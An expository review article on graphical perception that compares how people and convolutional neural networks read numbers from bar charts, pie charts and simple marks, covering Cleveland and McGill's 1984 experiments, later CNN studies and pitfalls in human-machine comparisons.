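# Comparing people and convolutional networks on reading charts: methods, results and limits

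## Reading numbers from charts, and the two readers compared

Graphical perception is the visual decoding of numbers from a chart. A chart shows numbers as positions, lengths, angles or areas, and readers usually make some error when they turn these back into numbers. In the 1920s, statisticians argued about that error in a series of papers in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* on whether bars or circles better show the parts of a whole. Experiments based on a general theory of chart reading date from 1984. Since 2018, researchers have also given the same reading tasks to convolutional neural networks (CNNs), computer models that pass an image through layers of learned local filters to produce an answer.

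### Visual encodings

A chart's visual encoding is the visual property it uses to represent numbers. Suppose a household divides its spending among five things in shares of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 percent. A bar chart encodes each share by position, which is the height at which the bar ends, read against the vertical scale. A pie chart encodes each share by the angle of its slice at the centre, which is 36 degrees for the 10 percent share and 108 degrees for the 30 percent share.

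Readers may use a different property of a chart from the one its designer intended. A bar with a higher top is also longer and has more ink, and a pie slice with a wider angle also has a longer arc and a larger area. Cleveland and McGill (1984) could therefore only conjecture, in *Graphical Perception*, that people mainly judge position when reading a bar chart and angle when reading a pie chart. Their paper gave the field its name and most of its methods.

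Cleveland and McGill ranked ten encodings by how accurately they expected people to read each one. Position along a common scale came first, followed by position on identical scales that do not line up, as when two charts sit in separate panels. Length, direction and angle tied for third, area was fourth, and volume and curvature tied for fifth. Shading and colour saturation, which many statistical maps rely on, came last. Encodings were tied where Cleveland and McGill had too little information to separate them. They left out hue because colours such as red and green have no single agreed order from small to large. They ranked the encodings only by accuracy, but added that a chart's main purpose is to show patterns and that a table would be better for conveying decimal places.

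Part of the ranking came from psychophysics, the experimental study of how perceived size relates to physical size. Stevens' power law states that p = k·a^α, where a is the actual magnitude, p is the perceived magnitude, and k and α are constants. When someone compares two magnitudes, k cancels, and the perceived ratio is the true ratio raised to the power α. Experiments tend to find that α is close to 1 for length, below 1 for area and lower still for volume. With an exponent of 0.8, for example, a circle with half the area of its neighbour would look 57 percent as large. A designer can't correct this for every reader by redrawing the circles, because the exponent differs from person to person.

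Weber's law explains why a scale helps. It holds that the smallest difference a person can reliably detect, the just noticeable difference, grows in proportion to the size of what is being judged. Someone who just notices 2 millimetres added to a 40-millimetre bar would need 4 millimetres on an 80-millimetre bar. Two separate bars of 90 and 93 millimetres differ by about 3 percent, and most people would struggle to say which is longer. If each bar sits inside a 100-millimetre frame, the empty parts measure 10 and 7 millimetres, a difference of 30 percent, which is easy to see. This was Cleveland and McGill's reason for ranking position on nonaligned scales above length alone.

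### The 1984 experiments

Cleveland and McGill ran two experiments to test the ranking they had drawn from theory. Later studies of CNNs have copied the position-length experiment most. Every chart in it showed either grouped bars, which all stand on the baseline, or stacked bars, where only the bottom segment does. Two bars or segments on each chart had a dot. In the ratio task, subjects first said which of the two was smaller and then estimated what percentage it was of the larger. The position of the dots defined five chart types.

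| Type | Chart | Position of the two dots | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grouped bars | Neighbouring bars in one group | Position |
| 2 | Stacked bars | Bottom segments of the two bars | Position |
| 3 | Grouped bars | Matching bars in two groups | Position |
| 4 | Stacked bars | Top segments of the two bars | Length |
| 5 | Stacked bars | Two adjoining segments of one bar | Length |

In types 1 to 3, both marked pieces start from the same line, so the reader only has to compare where they end. In types 4 and 5 they do not, so the reader has to compare their lengths.

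The marked values came from a list of ten, s_i = 10 × 10^((i−1)/12) for i from 1 to 10, which runs from 10 to 56.2, with each value about 21 percent larger than the one before. Cleveland and McGill formed ten pairs from the list, with ratios between 18 and 83 percent, and showed every pair once in each chart type, so no type had easier numbers than another. This made 50 charts. They asked subjects for "a quick visual judgment" and labeled the axes only at their ends; with a full set of tick marks, subjects could have read off two values and divided. Four of the 55 subjects had plainly not followed the instructions, and excluding them left 2,550 judgments from 51 subjects.

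On a logarithmic scale of error, position judgments were 1.4 to 2.5 times as accurate as length judgments. The 1.4 compares the better length type (type 4) with the worst position type (type 3), and the 2.5 compares length type 5 with position type 1. Converted to percentage points, the typical error was roughly 2.5 points for type 1, 3.5 for type 3, 5 for type 4 and 6.5 for type 5. Errors of about 16 points or more were 5.3 times as frequent on length judgments as on position judgments.

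Much of the error on type 5 was bias rather than scatter. People's answers were generally too low when the true ratio was between about 30 and 70 percent. This matters for any later comparison with a machine because a model could in principle reproduce a shared bias but not scatter.

In the position-angle experiment, Cleveland and McGill generated ten sets of five numbers, each adding up to 100, and drew each set as a bar chart and as a pie chart. The answer sheet showed which value was largest, and subjects estimated each of the other four as a percentage of it. Again 51 people gave usable answers. Position judgments were 1.96 times as accurate as angle judgments, and the pie chart had the smaller average error in only 3 of 40 comparisons. Cleveland and McGill concluded that designers should drop both pie charts and stacked bars, because a chart with a common scale can show the same data.

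These experiments tested only part of the ranking, comparing position with length and position with angle on particular charts. Cleveland and McGill said that, strictly, the results held only for those charts. They also found that errors grew from type 1 to type 3, although all three types require judging position on a common scale. The types differed in the sideways distance between the marked pieces, which was zero in type 1, 2.8 centimetres in type 2 and 5.6 centimetres in type 3. They therefore suggested revising the ranking to treat position as a range of tasks that get harder with distance.

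### Replications and disputes

Cleveland and McGill worked out more of the order in a follow-up submitted in 1986, *An experiment in graphical perception*. They showed 127 people dots, lines, angles and shapes without a chart, and asked them to compare each with a standard. The two kinds of position judgment were the most accurate, followed by length, then angle and slope together, then area. High school students, college students and technical professionals did about equally well, as had the technical and non-technical groups in 1984.

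In *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, Heer and Bostock (2010) moved the position-length experiment from paper to Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, with 50 people per chart at five cents a judgment. They had no control over screens, lighting or viewing distance, yet the five types came out in the same order. People did somewhat better on types 4 and 5 than the 1984 subjects had, but position still beat length by a significant margin. Heer and Bostock also put pie slices and circles into the same ratio format, so they could compare results directly, which the separate experiments of 1984 had not allowed. Angle and area were both significantly worse than position, and area was worse than angle. However, angle was not worse than length, which contradicts both the theory and the 1986 result with bare lines and angles. The evidence is therefore firm that position is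 best and that area does badly, but much less firm about the order of length and angle between them.

*Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) counts hundreds of publications over four decades that used the 1984 design as a template. The design has also drawn objections. *The Risks of Ranking* (2022) argues for more analysis of individuals, since conclusions about a population's average can hide differences between people. According to *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* (2026), the best encoding depends on the task and on the spread of the data, and axes and gridlines alone can raise or lower accuracy. These objections don't overturn the five-type result, but they do limit what "human performance" means in a comparison with a network, because it is an average over some dozens of people, on one task, with one style of chart.

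### How a CNN learns the ratio task

The 1984 subjects started with a page of instructions and five practice charts. A CNN gets no instructions and learns the task from images paired with the right answers, in the simplest case starting from random settings. *Evaluating ‘Graphical Perception’ with CNNs*, the 2018 study by Haehn, Tompkin and Pfister that began the line of comparisons, used a set-up that shows the steps well.

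The network receives a black-and-white chart as a grid of 100 by 100 pixels. Its first layer applies filters, which are 5 by 5 grids of numbers called weights. At every place in the image, the network multiplies each of the 25 pixels under the filter by the matching weight and adds the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern, which might be the top edge of a bar. Pooling then shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, traces both operations to research on the visual cortex of cats, where some cells respond to an edge at one exact spot and others respond to the same edge anywhere within a small region.

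The smallest CNN in the 2018 study, an old design called LeNet, filters and pools twice. The first 20 filters produce 20 maps, which pooling reduces to 50 by 50. Another 50 filters work on those maps, and pooling leaves 50 maps of 25 by 25, or 31,250 numbers in total. Each of 256 units computes its own weighted sum of all these numbers, and a weighted sum of the 256 results gives the network's estimate of the ratio. The network has about 8 million adjustable weights, nearly all of them in the step from the maps to the 256 units. The design doesn't specify that the two dotted bars are the ones that matter, so the network has to learn this in training.

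Training adjusts the network's weights to make its answers less wrong. If the true ratio is 0.38 and the network outputs 0.50, the error is 0.12 and its square is 0.0144. Because errors are squared, an error of 20 points counts four times as much as an error of 10. The training program averages the squared errors over a batch of 32 images, calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower that average, and shifts all the weights slightly in the better direction. Haehn and his co-authors had 60,000 training images for each task, so one pass through them took 1,875 such shifts, and they allowed up to 1,000 passes.

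Haehn and colleagues kept two further sets of 20,000 images separate from the training images. After every training pass, the program measured the error on one of these, the validation set, and it stopped training once ten passes had brought no improvement. The other, the test set, supplied the final score. The sets must be separate because a network with millions of weights can memorize its training images and their answers, and a good score on those images would be weak evidence that it can read charts. For the same reason, they added a little random noise to every image.

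### Familiar and unfamiliar charts

Unseen images may still be very similar to the training images, and the meaning of a test score depends on how similar they are. An in-distribution test uses new images generated by the same rules as the training images, while an out-of-distribution test uses images whose values or design differ from those in training.

In *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime*, Jiang, Chao and colleagues (2025) sorted the possible ratios between two bars in a bar chart into 94 narrow bins, from 0.06 to 0.99. For example, bars 19 and 45 pixels high fall into the 0.42 bin, as do bars 16 and 38 pixels high. The researchers reserved some bins for testing. They trained one group of networks on bins drawn at random from the rest, so that training and test ratios were spread over the same range. They trained another group on only the smallest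 ratios available, then gave it the same test. Unlike the first group, this group had not been trained on charts with two nearly equal bars.

The design of a chart can also change while its numbers stay the same. Cui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of CNNs on Relational Reasoning with Bar Charts*, changed the position of the chart's title, the background colour and the width of the bars. Moving the title does not change the right answer to the ratio task, but it does change the pixels that reach the network's filters.

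So the same chart can be in-distribution for one network and out-of-distribution for another, depending on what each was trained on. There is no comparable record of what people have seen. Adults have read an unknown number of bar charts before the experiment and have compared the lengths of other objects all their lives, so nobody can say exactly which test charts are new to them.

### What a comparison can ask

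After a person and a network have read the same charts, a researcher might ask three different questions: how well the network reads charts, whether it can predict people's answers, and whether it works the way human vision does.

On a type 5 chart with a true ratio of 50 percent, people might answer 45 on average because of their usual bias. A network that outputs 50 would read the chart correctly but miss the average human answer by five points. An output of 45 would be a less accurate reading but a better prediction of people's answers, though it wouldn't show how the network arrived at that number.

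A network's error against the true values on unseen charts shows how well it reads charts. The unseen charts should include ones as varied as those the network will be used on. Human scores serve only as a comparison here. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, would class such a network as a tool, a means to an end with no scientific interest in itself.

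Testing whether a network predicts people's answers requires comparing the two on each chart, not just comparing their average errors. If one reader is always five points too high and another always five points too low, their errors are the same size on average, but their answers differ by ten points on every chart. People also differ from one another, and how much they agree is a sensible standard for the model. Wichmann and Geirhos call a network that passes this test a statistical model, meaning one that gets from inputs to the right outputs by any method.

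To claim that a network works as human vision does is to make a claim about that route, so it requires what they term a mechanistic model, whose parts stand for the causes of the behaviour. Similar answers are relevant evidence but are not enough to establish the claim. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) score vision models by their agreement with human responses, but say outright that such agreement does not imply human-like mechanisms. Researchers who study object recognition have looked for more direct evidence. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) compared the activity inside networks with recordings from neurons in monkeys, and compared the parts of a photograph that networks relied on with the parts that people marked as important.

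Whether a score is good depends on the goal. A network that read stacked bars with a tenth of the human error would be a success for an engineer who wants to extract data from charts. For someone modelling human vision, the same result would be a mismatch between the model and the data, as Lindsay notes of networks that outperform people.

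## The first large comparison of people and CNNs

For a 2018 study, Haehn and colleagues trained more than 2,500 networks to compare with people in five experiments. The networks read single marks more accurately than people did, and read bar and pie charts about as well. They did far worse than people on the position-length experiment, and Haehn and colleagues concluded that CNNs could not do the task. Two groups that both included Haehn and Pfister overturned that result in 2025, when they reported CNNs that beat people on it.

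### Networks, images and people

The smallest network was a multilayer perceptron, which has no filters and passes all 10,000 pixels of the image directly to 256 units. Haehn and colleagues included it to see whether charts this simple needed a CNN. The three CNNs were LeNet (two layers of filters), VGG19 (16 layers) and Xception (36 layers). All three end in 256 units, like the perceptron. VGG19 and Xception had done well on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that networks sort into 1,000 categories.

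The researchers trained two versions each of VGG19 and Xception, which brought the total to six networks. One version was trained from scratch, starting from random weights. The other was pre-trained, meaning that it kept the filters it had learned from ImageNet photographs, and only its last layers learned from charts. People read charts with the same visual system they use for everything else, so filters learned from photographs might have helped.

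All the networks trained on the same small, noisy black-and-white images as LeNet. Each task had 60,000 images for training, 20,000 for validation and 20,000 for testing. The values in the test images did not occur in training. Haehn and colleagues trained each network 12 times, with a new random split of the images each time, but trained the from-scratch versions of VGG19 and Xception only four times because they took much longer. Every network in every experiment had the same learning rate (the size of the changes to its weights) and training method.

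Haehn and colleagues reused human data from earlier studies for two of their five experiments. For bars against pies, they used the scores of the 51 subjects from 1984, and for the position-length experiment they added the scores of Heer and Bostock's 50 online workers. For the other three experiments, they recruited 25 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person judged ten images in each of 14 conditions, after three practice images per condition, and earned six cents an image. The instructions asked for a quick visual judgment, as in 1984, but people spent an average of 27 seconds on each image.

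The study reports accuracy as midmean log absolute error (MLAE), the logarithmic measure from 1984. Lower scores are better, and each increase of 1 roughly doubles the error. A score of 0 means an error of about 1 point, 2 means about 4 points, and 4 means about 16. A point is one percentage point of the ratio in the ratio tasks, and 1 percent of the range of possible answers in the others. Random guessing scored between 4.6 and 4.8 on most tasks, which is an error of about 24 to 28 points.

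### Reading a single mark

The first experiment covered nine of the ten encodings in the 1984 ranking, leaving out colour saturation. Each image showed one simple figure, such as a spot beside a scale, and the network had to output the value it encoded. In harder versions, the figure's position or size also varied between images.

VGG19 trained from scratch did best, with an average score of 0.404, or an error of about 1.2 points. The pre-trained VGG19 scored 0.979 (1.8 points), Xception 1.511 from scratch and 1.627 pre-trained (both just under 3 points), LeNet 2.125 (4 points) and the perceptron 2.943 (7.6 points). Haehn and colleagues had expected larger networks to do better, but Xception did worse than VGG19, although it has more layers and weights and does better on photographs. Pre-training on photographs did not help either network. The researchers advised others to start with VGG19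 and train it from scratch on charts.

People were much less accurate than VGG19 trained from scratch, which beat them on all nine encodings. *Evaluating Graphical Perception Capabilities of Vision Transformers* (Poonam, Vázquez and Ropinski, 2026) lists the crowd workers' scores, which the 2018 paper mostly shows as plots. Their errors ranged from about 9 points for position on nonaligned scales to 36 points for volume, which is worse than guessing. But the network had trained on images of the same kind, and its errors grew quickly when marks moved or thickened in ways not included in the training images.

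The order of difficulty varied considerably between networks. In this table, 1 is the most accurate encoding, and the 1984 column gives Cleveland and McGill's ranking for people, including ties.

| Encoding | People (1984 ranking) | Perceptron | LeNet | VGG19, from scratch | Xception, from scratch | VGG19 and Xception, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, common scale | 1 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
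| Position, nonaligned scales | 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Length | 3 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Direction | 3 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Angle | 3 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Area | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Volume | 5 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Curvature | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Shading | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 3 |

Direction and angle were hard for every network. Area ranked first for three of the six, while Cleveland and McGill had ranked it well below position and length for people. The two pre-trained networks had identical rankings, and Haehn and colleagues took this as a sign that both had learned similar information from photographs.

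These ranks need some caution because a tiny difference can decide a rank. VGG19 trained from scratch had only four training runs, and its results on its three best encodings (area, length and position on a common scale) were within a tenth of a point of each other. The human column also needs caution because it is based partly on theory. The 25 crowd workers did about as well on angle as on position along a common scale, and slightly worse on length than on angle.

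### Bars against pies

The second experiment repeated the position-angle experiment, in which the reader estimates four values as ratios of the largest. A dot marked the largest value. In 1984 the numbers could differ by as little as 0.1, but an image of 100 by 100 pixels can't show differences that small, so Haehn and colleagues set the minimum difference to one pixel.

Networks scored 2.176 on average for bars and 3.296 for pies. These scores correspond to errors of about 4.4 and 9.7 points, so the networks were about 2.2 times as accurate with bars, compared with 1.96 times for people in 1984. The networks also learned bars faster. Their squared error on validation images during training averaged 0.037 for bars and 0.052 for pies.

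The size of the gap depended heavily on the network:

| Network | Error on bars (points) | Error on pies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 5.5 | 17 |
| LeNet | 3.6 | 12 |
| VGG19, pre-trained | 5.9 | 12 |
| Xception, pre-trained | 4.9 | 8.4 |
| Xception, from scratch | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| VGG19, from scratch | 2.1 | 2.3 |

The perceptron's and LeNet's errors were about three times as large on pies as on bars. For VGG19 trained from scratch, the most accurate of the six networks, the difference was not statistically significant. The effect therefore ran in the same direction in the networks as in people, but the match was weakest in the most accurate network. Whether this has any bearing on human vision is a separate question.

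The averages of 2.176 and 3.296 also understate what the best networks could do, because they count every training run equally, and the two most accurate networks had four runs each while the other four had 12. In later work, Poonam and colleagues print these averages in a column headed VGG19, but VGG19 itself, trained from scratch, scored 1.153 and 1.297.

### The position-length failure

In the third experiment, Haehn and colleagues gave the networks the ratio task on the five chart types from 1984, drawn without axes or labels. A single pixel marked each of the two bars to be compared. Their heights came from the original list of ten values, and the other eight bars had random heights between 10 and 93 pixels.

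The networks did badly on every type. In the table, the human scores are the 1984 means as Poonam and colleagues list them, and the network scores are averages over all six networks. Errors, in points, are in brackets.

| Type | Judgment | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Position, neighbouring bars | 1.40 (2.5) | 3.956 (15) |
| 2 | Position, bottom segments | 1.72 (3.2) | 3.952 (15) |
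| 3 | Position, separate groups | 1.84 (3.5) | 4.349 (20) |
| 4 | Length, top segments | 2.35 (5.0) | 3.668 (13) |
| 5 | Length, segments of one bar | 2.72 (6.5) | 3.902 (15) |

If the true ratio is 50 percent, a person looking at a type 1 chart would typically answer around 47 or 53, and a network around 35 or 65. People got steadily worse from type 1 to type 5, while the networks showed no such trend. The networks' accuracy differed significantly only between types 3 and 4, where they judged length more accurately than position, the reverse of the pattern in people.

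The type averages are weak evidence that the networks had learned to compare the marked bars at all. Random guessing scored 4.7 here, so the networks appear to have learned something, but giving the same answer to every chart can also beat random guessing. The ten heights form 45 pairs, and the ratios of those pairs average 54 percent. Someone who always answered 54 would be off by 17 points on average and would score about 4, in the middle of the networks' range.

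The people tested in 1984 had judged all five types in one session, so Haehn and colleagues also trained networks on a mixture of the five. They expected these networks to do as well as those trained on a single type. Instead, the average score was 4.358, which is an error of about 20 points and worse than the score for any single type. Training on five times as much data made the result worse still. VGG19 trained from scratch looked more promising on the mixture, but its scores varied widely between runs.

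Later work overturned this result. According to Cui and colleagues, the best score in the 2018 study for type 1 was VGG19's 3.51, an error of about 11 points. They repeated the experiment with eight network designs and the same ten heights, and every design beat that score. Even a plain perceptron reached 0.35, or about 1 point, which is better than people's 1.40. The failure came from the training rather than the networks' design. Cui and colleagues changed the training settings, while the networks in *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* used the 2018 settings and learned from many more bar heights.

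### Framed bars and dot clouds

The fourth experiment tested Cleveland and McGill's argument that a frame makes two nearly equal bars easier to compare. Each image showed two bars, either bare or inside frames. Their lengths varied over about 12 pixels out of 60, and each bar was shifted up or down by up to 20 pixels. The task was to give both lengths.

The frames helped the 25 crowd workers. Their score improved from 3.928 to 3.336, so their typical error fell from about 15 points to 10. The networks averaged 1.867 without frames and 1.982 with them, or 3.5 and 3.8 points, and the difference was not significant. Haehn and colleagues therefore rejected their prediction that frames would help networks too. However, the networks had little room to improve, because an error of 3.5 points on a range of about 12 pixels is less than half a pixel.

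In the fifth experiment, each image began with 10, 100 or 1,000 randomly placed dots, and the researchers added up to ten more. People and networks estimated the number of added dots. With 10 initial dots, people were off by 17 percent of the range, or a little under two dots. VGG19 was the only network to get within 10 percent, or about one dot. With 100 initial dots, no network did better than guessing, and people were off by 42 percent.

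With 1,000 initial dots, people were typically off by 44 percent, or about four dots, and VGG19 by about 3 percent, or about a third of a dot. People did worse than random guessing because they tended to give high numbers.

Haehn and colleagues attributed VGG19's success to addition. A network can in principle add up all the dot pixels and subtract 1,000, and the layers of a CNN are well suited to summing over an image. This reasonably explains the result at 1,000 dots, but the same method would also work at 100 dots, where every network failed. They suggested that adding becomes easier than counting when there are very many dots. Given the reversal of the position-length result, it is at least as plausible that training failed at 100 dots, but the study didn't test which explanation is right.

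### What the study measured and what it inferred

Haehn and colleagues concluded that CNNs were "not currently a good model for human graphical perception" because the networks did not predict human performance and succeeded and failed on different tasks from people. They also wrote that this implicitly showed that the mechanisms of CNNs and people were "not comparable".

The study measured the average size of the errors on each task. These averages show that the networks, trained in this way, did not reproduce human accuracy. A network with an error of 1 point is a poor prediction of a person with an error of 10. The averages do not show how people or networks arrived at their answers. The study did not check whether people and networks went wrong on the same images, and it did not directly test which parts of a chart the networks relied on. Differences in accuracy can also come from practice,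 and the networks had 60,000 solved examples for each task.

Their explanation of the position-length failure was an inference of this kind. They calculated that the task allows about 9 × 10^16 different charts, and argued that none of the networks had the capacity to learn that many. In their view, people solve the task easily because they have an abstract concept of length and can apply it to a new chart after a few examples. They concluded that the task needed new network designs.

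Some of the study's own results already counted against the argument from capacity. The hardest version of the single-mark length task had 864,000 variations and the hardest area task had 16,000, yet VGG19 was about equally accurate on both. A cloud of 10 dots has about 3 × 10^33 possible arrangements, and VGG19 came within one dot on that task. The later reruns disproved the argument, because VGG19 solved the position-length task without any change to its basic design.

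They also claimed that CNNs interpolate, estimating an answer from similar training images instead of applying a general idea of length. This claim has better evidence, since accuracy fell sharply when the test images differed from the training images, but they still inferred the mechanism from the pattern of errors.

The reversal removed the study's most striking mismatch, a task that people found easy and networks could not do, but it did not make the networks resemble people. If CNNs are also more accurate than people on bar charts, they still fail to predict human errors, now because they make too few errors rather than too many. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) still describes CNNs and similar models as often diverging from human perception in chart reading, and finds this unsurprising because they are trained to be accurate, not to match the human visual system.

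## Giving people and networks the same test

When a network scores better or worse than people, the cause may be the test rather than how either of them reads charts. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes this problem using a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a person or machine is capable of, and performance, which is how well they do on a particular occasion. Someone who sees that one bar is 62 percent of another but rounds the answer to 60 has made an error of performance, but gets the same score as someone who misjudged it as 60 percent.

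People and networks may get different numbers, images, questions, amounts of practice and viewing times. Any of these mismatches can create a false difference between them or hide a real one. The result can also depend on which people are tested.

### The numbers on the charts

The ten bar heights that Cleveland and McGill used in 1984 rise in equal percentage steps, so the ratio of two heights depends only on how many steps apart they are. Neighbouring heights, for example, always have a ratio of 82.5 percent. The 45 possible pairs therefore have only nine different ratios, and Cleveland and McGill used seven of them.

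Haehn and colleagues rounded heights such as 12.1 and 14.7 to whole pixels, which gave the 45 pairs 43 different ratios. After rounding, the ratios of neighbouring heights range from 80 percent (12 and 15 pixels) to 85 percent (22 and 26 pixels). Rounding can change the right answer by 2.5 percentage points, which is as large as people's typical error on the easiest charts. Researchers can account for this by scoring each answer against the rounded ratio, but human scores from 1984 and network scores from rounded heights still come from slightly different questions.

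The mismatch is larger in *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime*, the 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues. Its 63 human subjects judged charts made from the ten rounded heights. The main text gives 45 pairs of heights, but the appendix gives 39 because the researchers left out six pairs with ratios near 22 and 32 percent, as was done in 1984. The paper reports 37 different ratios, which is consistent only with the 39 pairs. These ratios fall into 23 of the study's 94 ratio bins, between 18 and 85 percent.

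The bars in the networks' charts could be any whole number of pixels tall from 5 to 85, which makes 3,240 pairs and fills all 94 bins. For each run, the researchers drew 19 bins at random for the test. On average, only four or five of those were among the 23 bins that people judged. Even within a shared bin, the charts could differ. In the 68 percent bin, people saw bars of 15 and 22 pixels, 26 and 38, or 38 and 56, while a network might get 17 and 25 or 34 and 50. The other bars on each chart had random heights. People and networks therefore had similar charts in some bins but no common set of images.

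Jiang and colleagues did not limit the comparison to shared bins. They report an average error of 5.6 points for people and 1.3 points for networks trained on every bin not reserved for testing or validation. Accuracy varies with the ratio, so part of this fourfold difference could come from the different mix of ratios. But they also plotted the errors ratio by ratio, and networks whose training covered the whole range had lower errors than people. The finding that these networks read the charts more accurately is therefore fairly safe, but the size of the difference is less certain. Jiang and colleagues warn that a comparison without "a fixed and identical test set" may not be fair, and they gave all the networks the same tests but gave people a different one.

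Jiang and colleagues ran a second comparison, in which the height of the taller bar varied, using 4,903 judgments by 50 people from a 2014 study by Talbot, Setlur and Anand. The taller bar in that study was always 50, 100 or 150 pixels high on a 200-pixel chart, equivalent to 25, 50 or 75 pixels on the networks' 100-pixel charts. The networks were tested on taller bars as short as 6 pixels, and they made larger errors when the taller bar was 15 pixels or less. These short bars made the test harder for the networks, but their average error was 1.9 points, compared with 5.8 for people. The networks' advantage would probably have been larger if the heights had matched.

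### The recognition gap

Even when people and networks see identical images, the comparison can create a false difference if the images were chosen to suit one of them. The best-known case comes from object recognition, where Ullman, Assif, Fetaya and Harari (2016) studied how little of a photograph people need to name the object in it. Fortune (2016) reported that 14,000 people took part.

The researchers repeatedly cropped each photograph or lowered its resolution until more than half of the people failed to recognise the object. This gave them the smallest version that people could still recognise and slightly reduced versions that they could not. The recognition gap is the difference between the two success rates. If 90 percent of people recognise the smallest recognisable version and 20 percent recognise a slightly reduced one, the gap is 0.7.

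People had an average gap of 0.71. Computer vision programs had a gap of 0.14 on the same crops, so the programs' success declined much more gradually. Ullman and his co-authors concluded that human vision uses features and processes that are critical for recognition and that current models lack.

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, noticed that the search for crops had used only human answers, and repeated it with BagNet-33, a CNN that bases its decision on patches of 33 by 33 pixels. Starting from a whole photograph, their program made smaller or blurrier versions and kept the one to which BagNet-33 gave the highest probability of the right answer. It repeated this step until every further reduction brought that probability below 0.5. The network's gap was 0.99 on the crops chosen this way from the original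 photographs, and it was also large on a set of ImageNet photographs.

A similar search therefore produced a sharp drop in both people and the machine. The method partly guarantees this, because the search stops where one observer begins to fail. That observer must show some drop, but another may have failed earlier or may still succeed. An earlier study had found the reverse of the 2016 pattern, with a small gap for people on crops chosen by a machine. By the 2016 study's reasoning, this would mean that people lack processes critical for recognition, a conclusion Funke and colleagues call an obvious overreach.

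People and the network still rely on different parts of a photograph. Firestone considers this difference less significant than the one originally claimed, that human recognition is a fundamentally different kind of process. The new result removes the evidence for that claim, but it doesn't show that people and networks recognise objects in the same way.

Funke and colleagues offer a checklist of five points for such studies, and the recognition gap illustrates the second. They demonstrate other points with networks that detect closed outlines and judge whether two shapes are the same. Applied to charts, the list is roughly this:

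1. Isolate the property in question. People and networks differ in many ways at once, so a difference in their scores rarely has one obvious cause.
2. Align the conditions, and state openly any differences that remain.
3. Separate what is sufficient for a task from what is necessary. A network may read bars well by a method that people don't use.
4. Test how far a finding extends. A result for bar charts may not hold for pie charts.
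5. Resist human bias. Researchers tend to design tests around what people find natural, and to see human reasons behind a machine's behaviour.

The 1984 heights resemble the human-chosen crops because Cleveland and McGill selected them to study people. Jiang and colleagues argue that networks trained only on such a small set are at a disadvantage. The right way to match a test therefore depends on the claim. To show that a network reads certain charts more accurately than people, researchers should give both the same charts. Before concluding that networks cannot compare lengths, researchers should give them suitable training and images, just as people get instructions they can understand.

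### Pixels, eyes and axes

Jiang and colleagues showed people and networks charts with the same proportions but very different levels of detail. The networks got images of 100 by 100 pixels. People saw vector charts, which stay sharp at any size. Each was at least 300 screen pixels high, so a 10-pixel bar in the original design took up at least 30. Jiang and colleagues suggest that pooling in the networks loses the detail of short bars, and they recommend larger images or networks designed for small objects. According to Weber's law, people's ratio judgments should depend much less on bar size. Some of the difference between people and networks on charts with short bars may therefore come from image size.

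Even when the images are identical, people and networks receive different visual information. Firestone notes that human vision is sharp only around the point where someone is looking, while a digital image can be equally sharp everywhere. On a type 3 chart, where the marked bars stand in separate groups, people may have to look from one bar to the other and remember a height, whereas a network receives both bars at once.

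One solution is to give the machine a human limit. Researchers can make a network misread a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. In an experiment that Firestone describes, Elsayed and colleagues placed a model of the retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that would still fool them. The networks classified a cat as a dog only when the changes added visible doglike features, and people who saw the changed picture briefly also called it a dog. Part of the apparent difference between human and machine vision had therefore come from the limits of the eye. The chart studies of 2018 and 2025 did not filter their images in this way.

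Axes are easier to match, although the 2018 position-length experiment compared networks that had no axes in their images with people who had seen axes. Heer and Bostock tested the effects of chart size and gridline spacing. A network can't use a scale that isn't in its image, so a fair comparison would give people and networks the same axes or none.

### The question

In the ratio task, people usually type a whole number, while a network can output 0.6183. People also round further. In *The Risks of Ranking* (2022), Davis and colleagues collected 130,800 judgments from 109 people, and about 70 percent of the answers ended in 0 or 5. When the true ratio was 60 percent, 373 answers were exactly 55 and 214 were between 56 and 59.

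If the true ratios are spread evenly, a person with perfect vision who rounds every answer to the nearest 5 will be off by 1.25 points on average, about as much as the best-trained networks of Jiang and colleagues, which were off by 1.3. People's actual error of 5.6 points is too large for rounding alone to explain, but some of it has nothing to do with how well they see. Rounding can help when the true ratios are multiples of 5, as nearly all of them were in the test by Davis and colleagues. They estimate that the average person got about a quarter of the bar charts exactly right.

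A demanding question can also hide what people perceive. *Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) studied this with sound. Earlier researchers had garbled spoken commands by removing audio features that a speech-recognition program did not need. The program still recognized the commands, but no listener could write them down, and the researchers called them unintelligible to people.

Lepori and Firestone produced garbled speech by the same method and asked easier questions. They ran five experiments, each with 100 people recruited online. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

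| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Choose which of two clips is speech, when the other is the same clip played backwards | 70.6% |
| Say whether a single clip is speech | 62.2% |
| Choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| Choose the missing word, with the options shown only after the clip has played | 67.8% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum such as "six minus two" | 64.6% |

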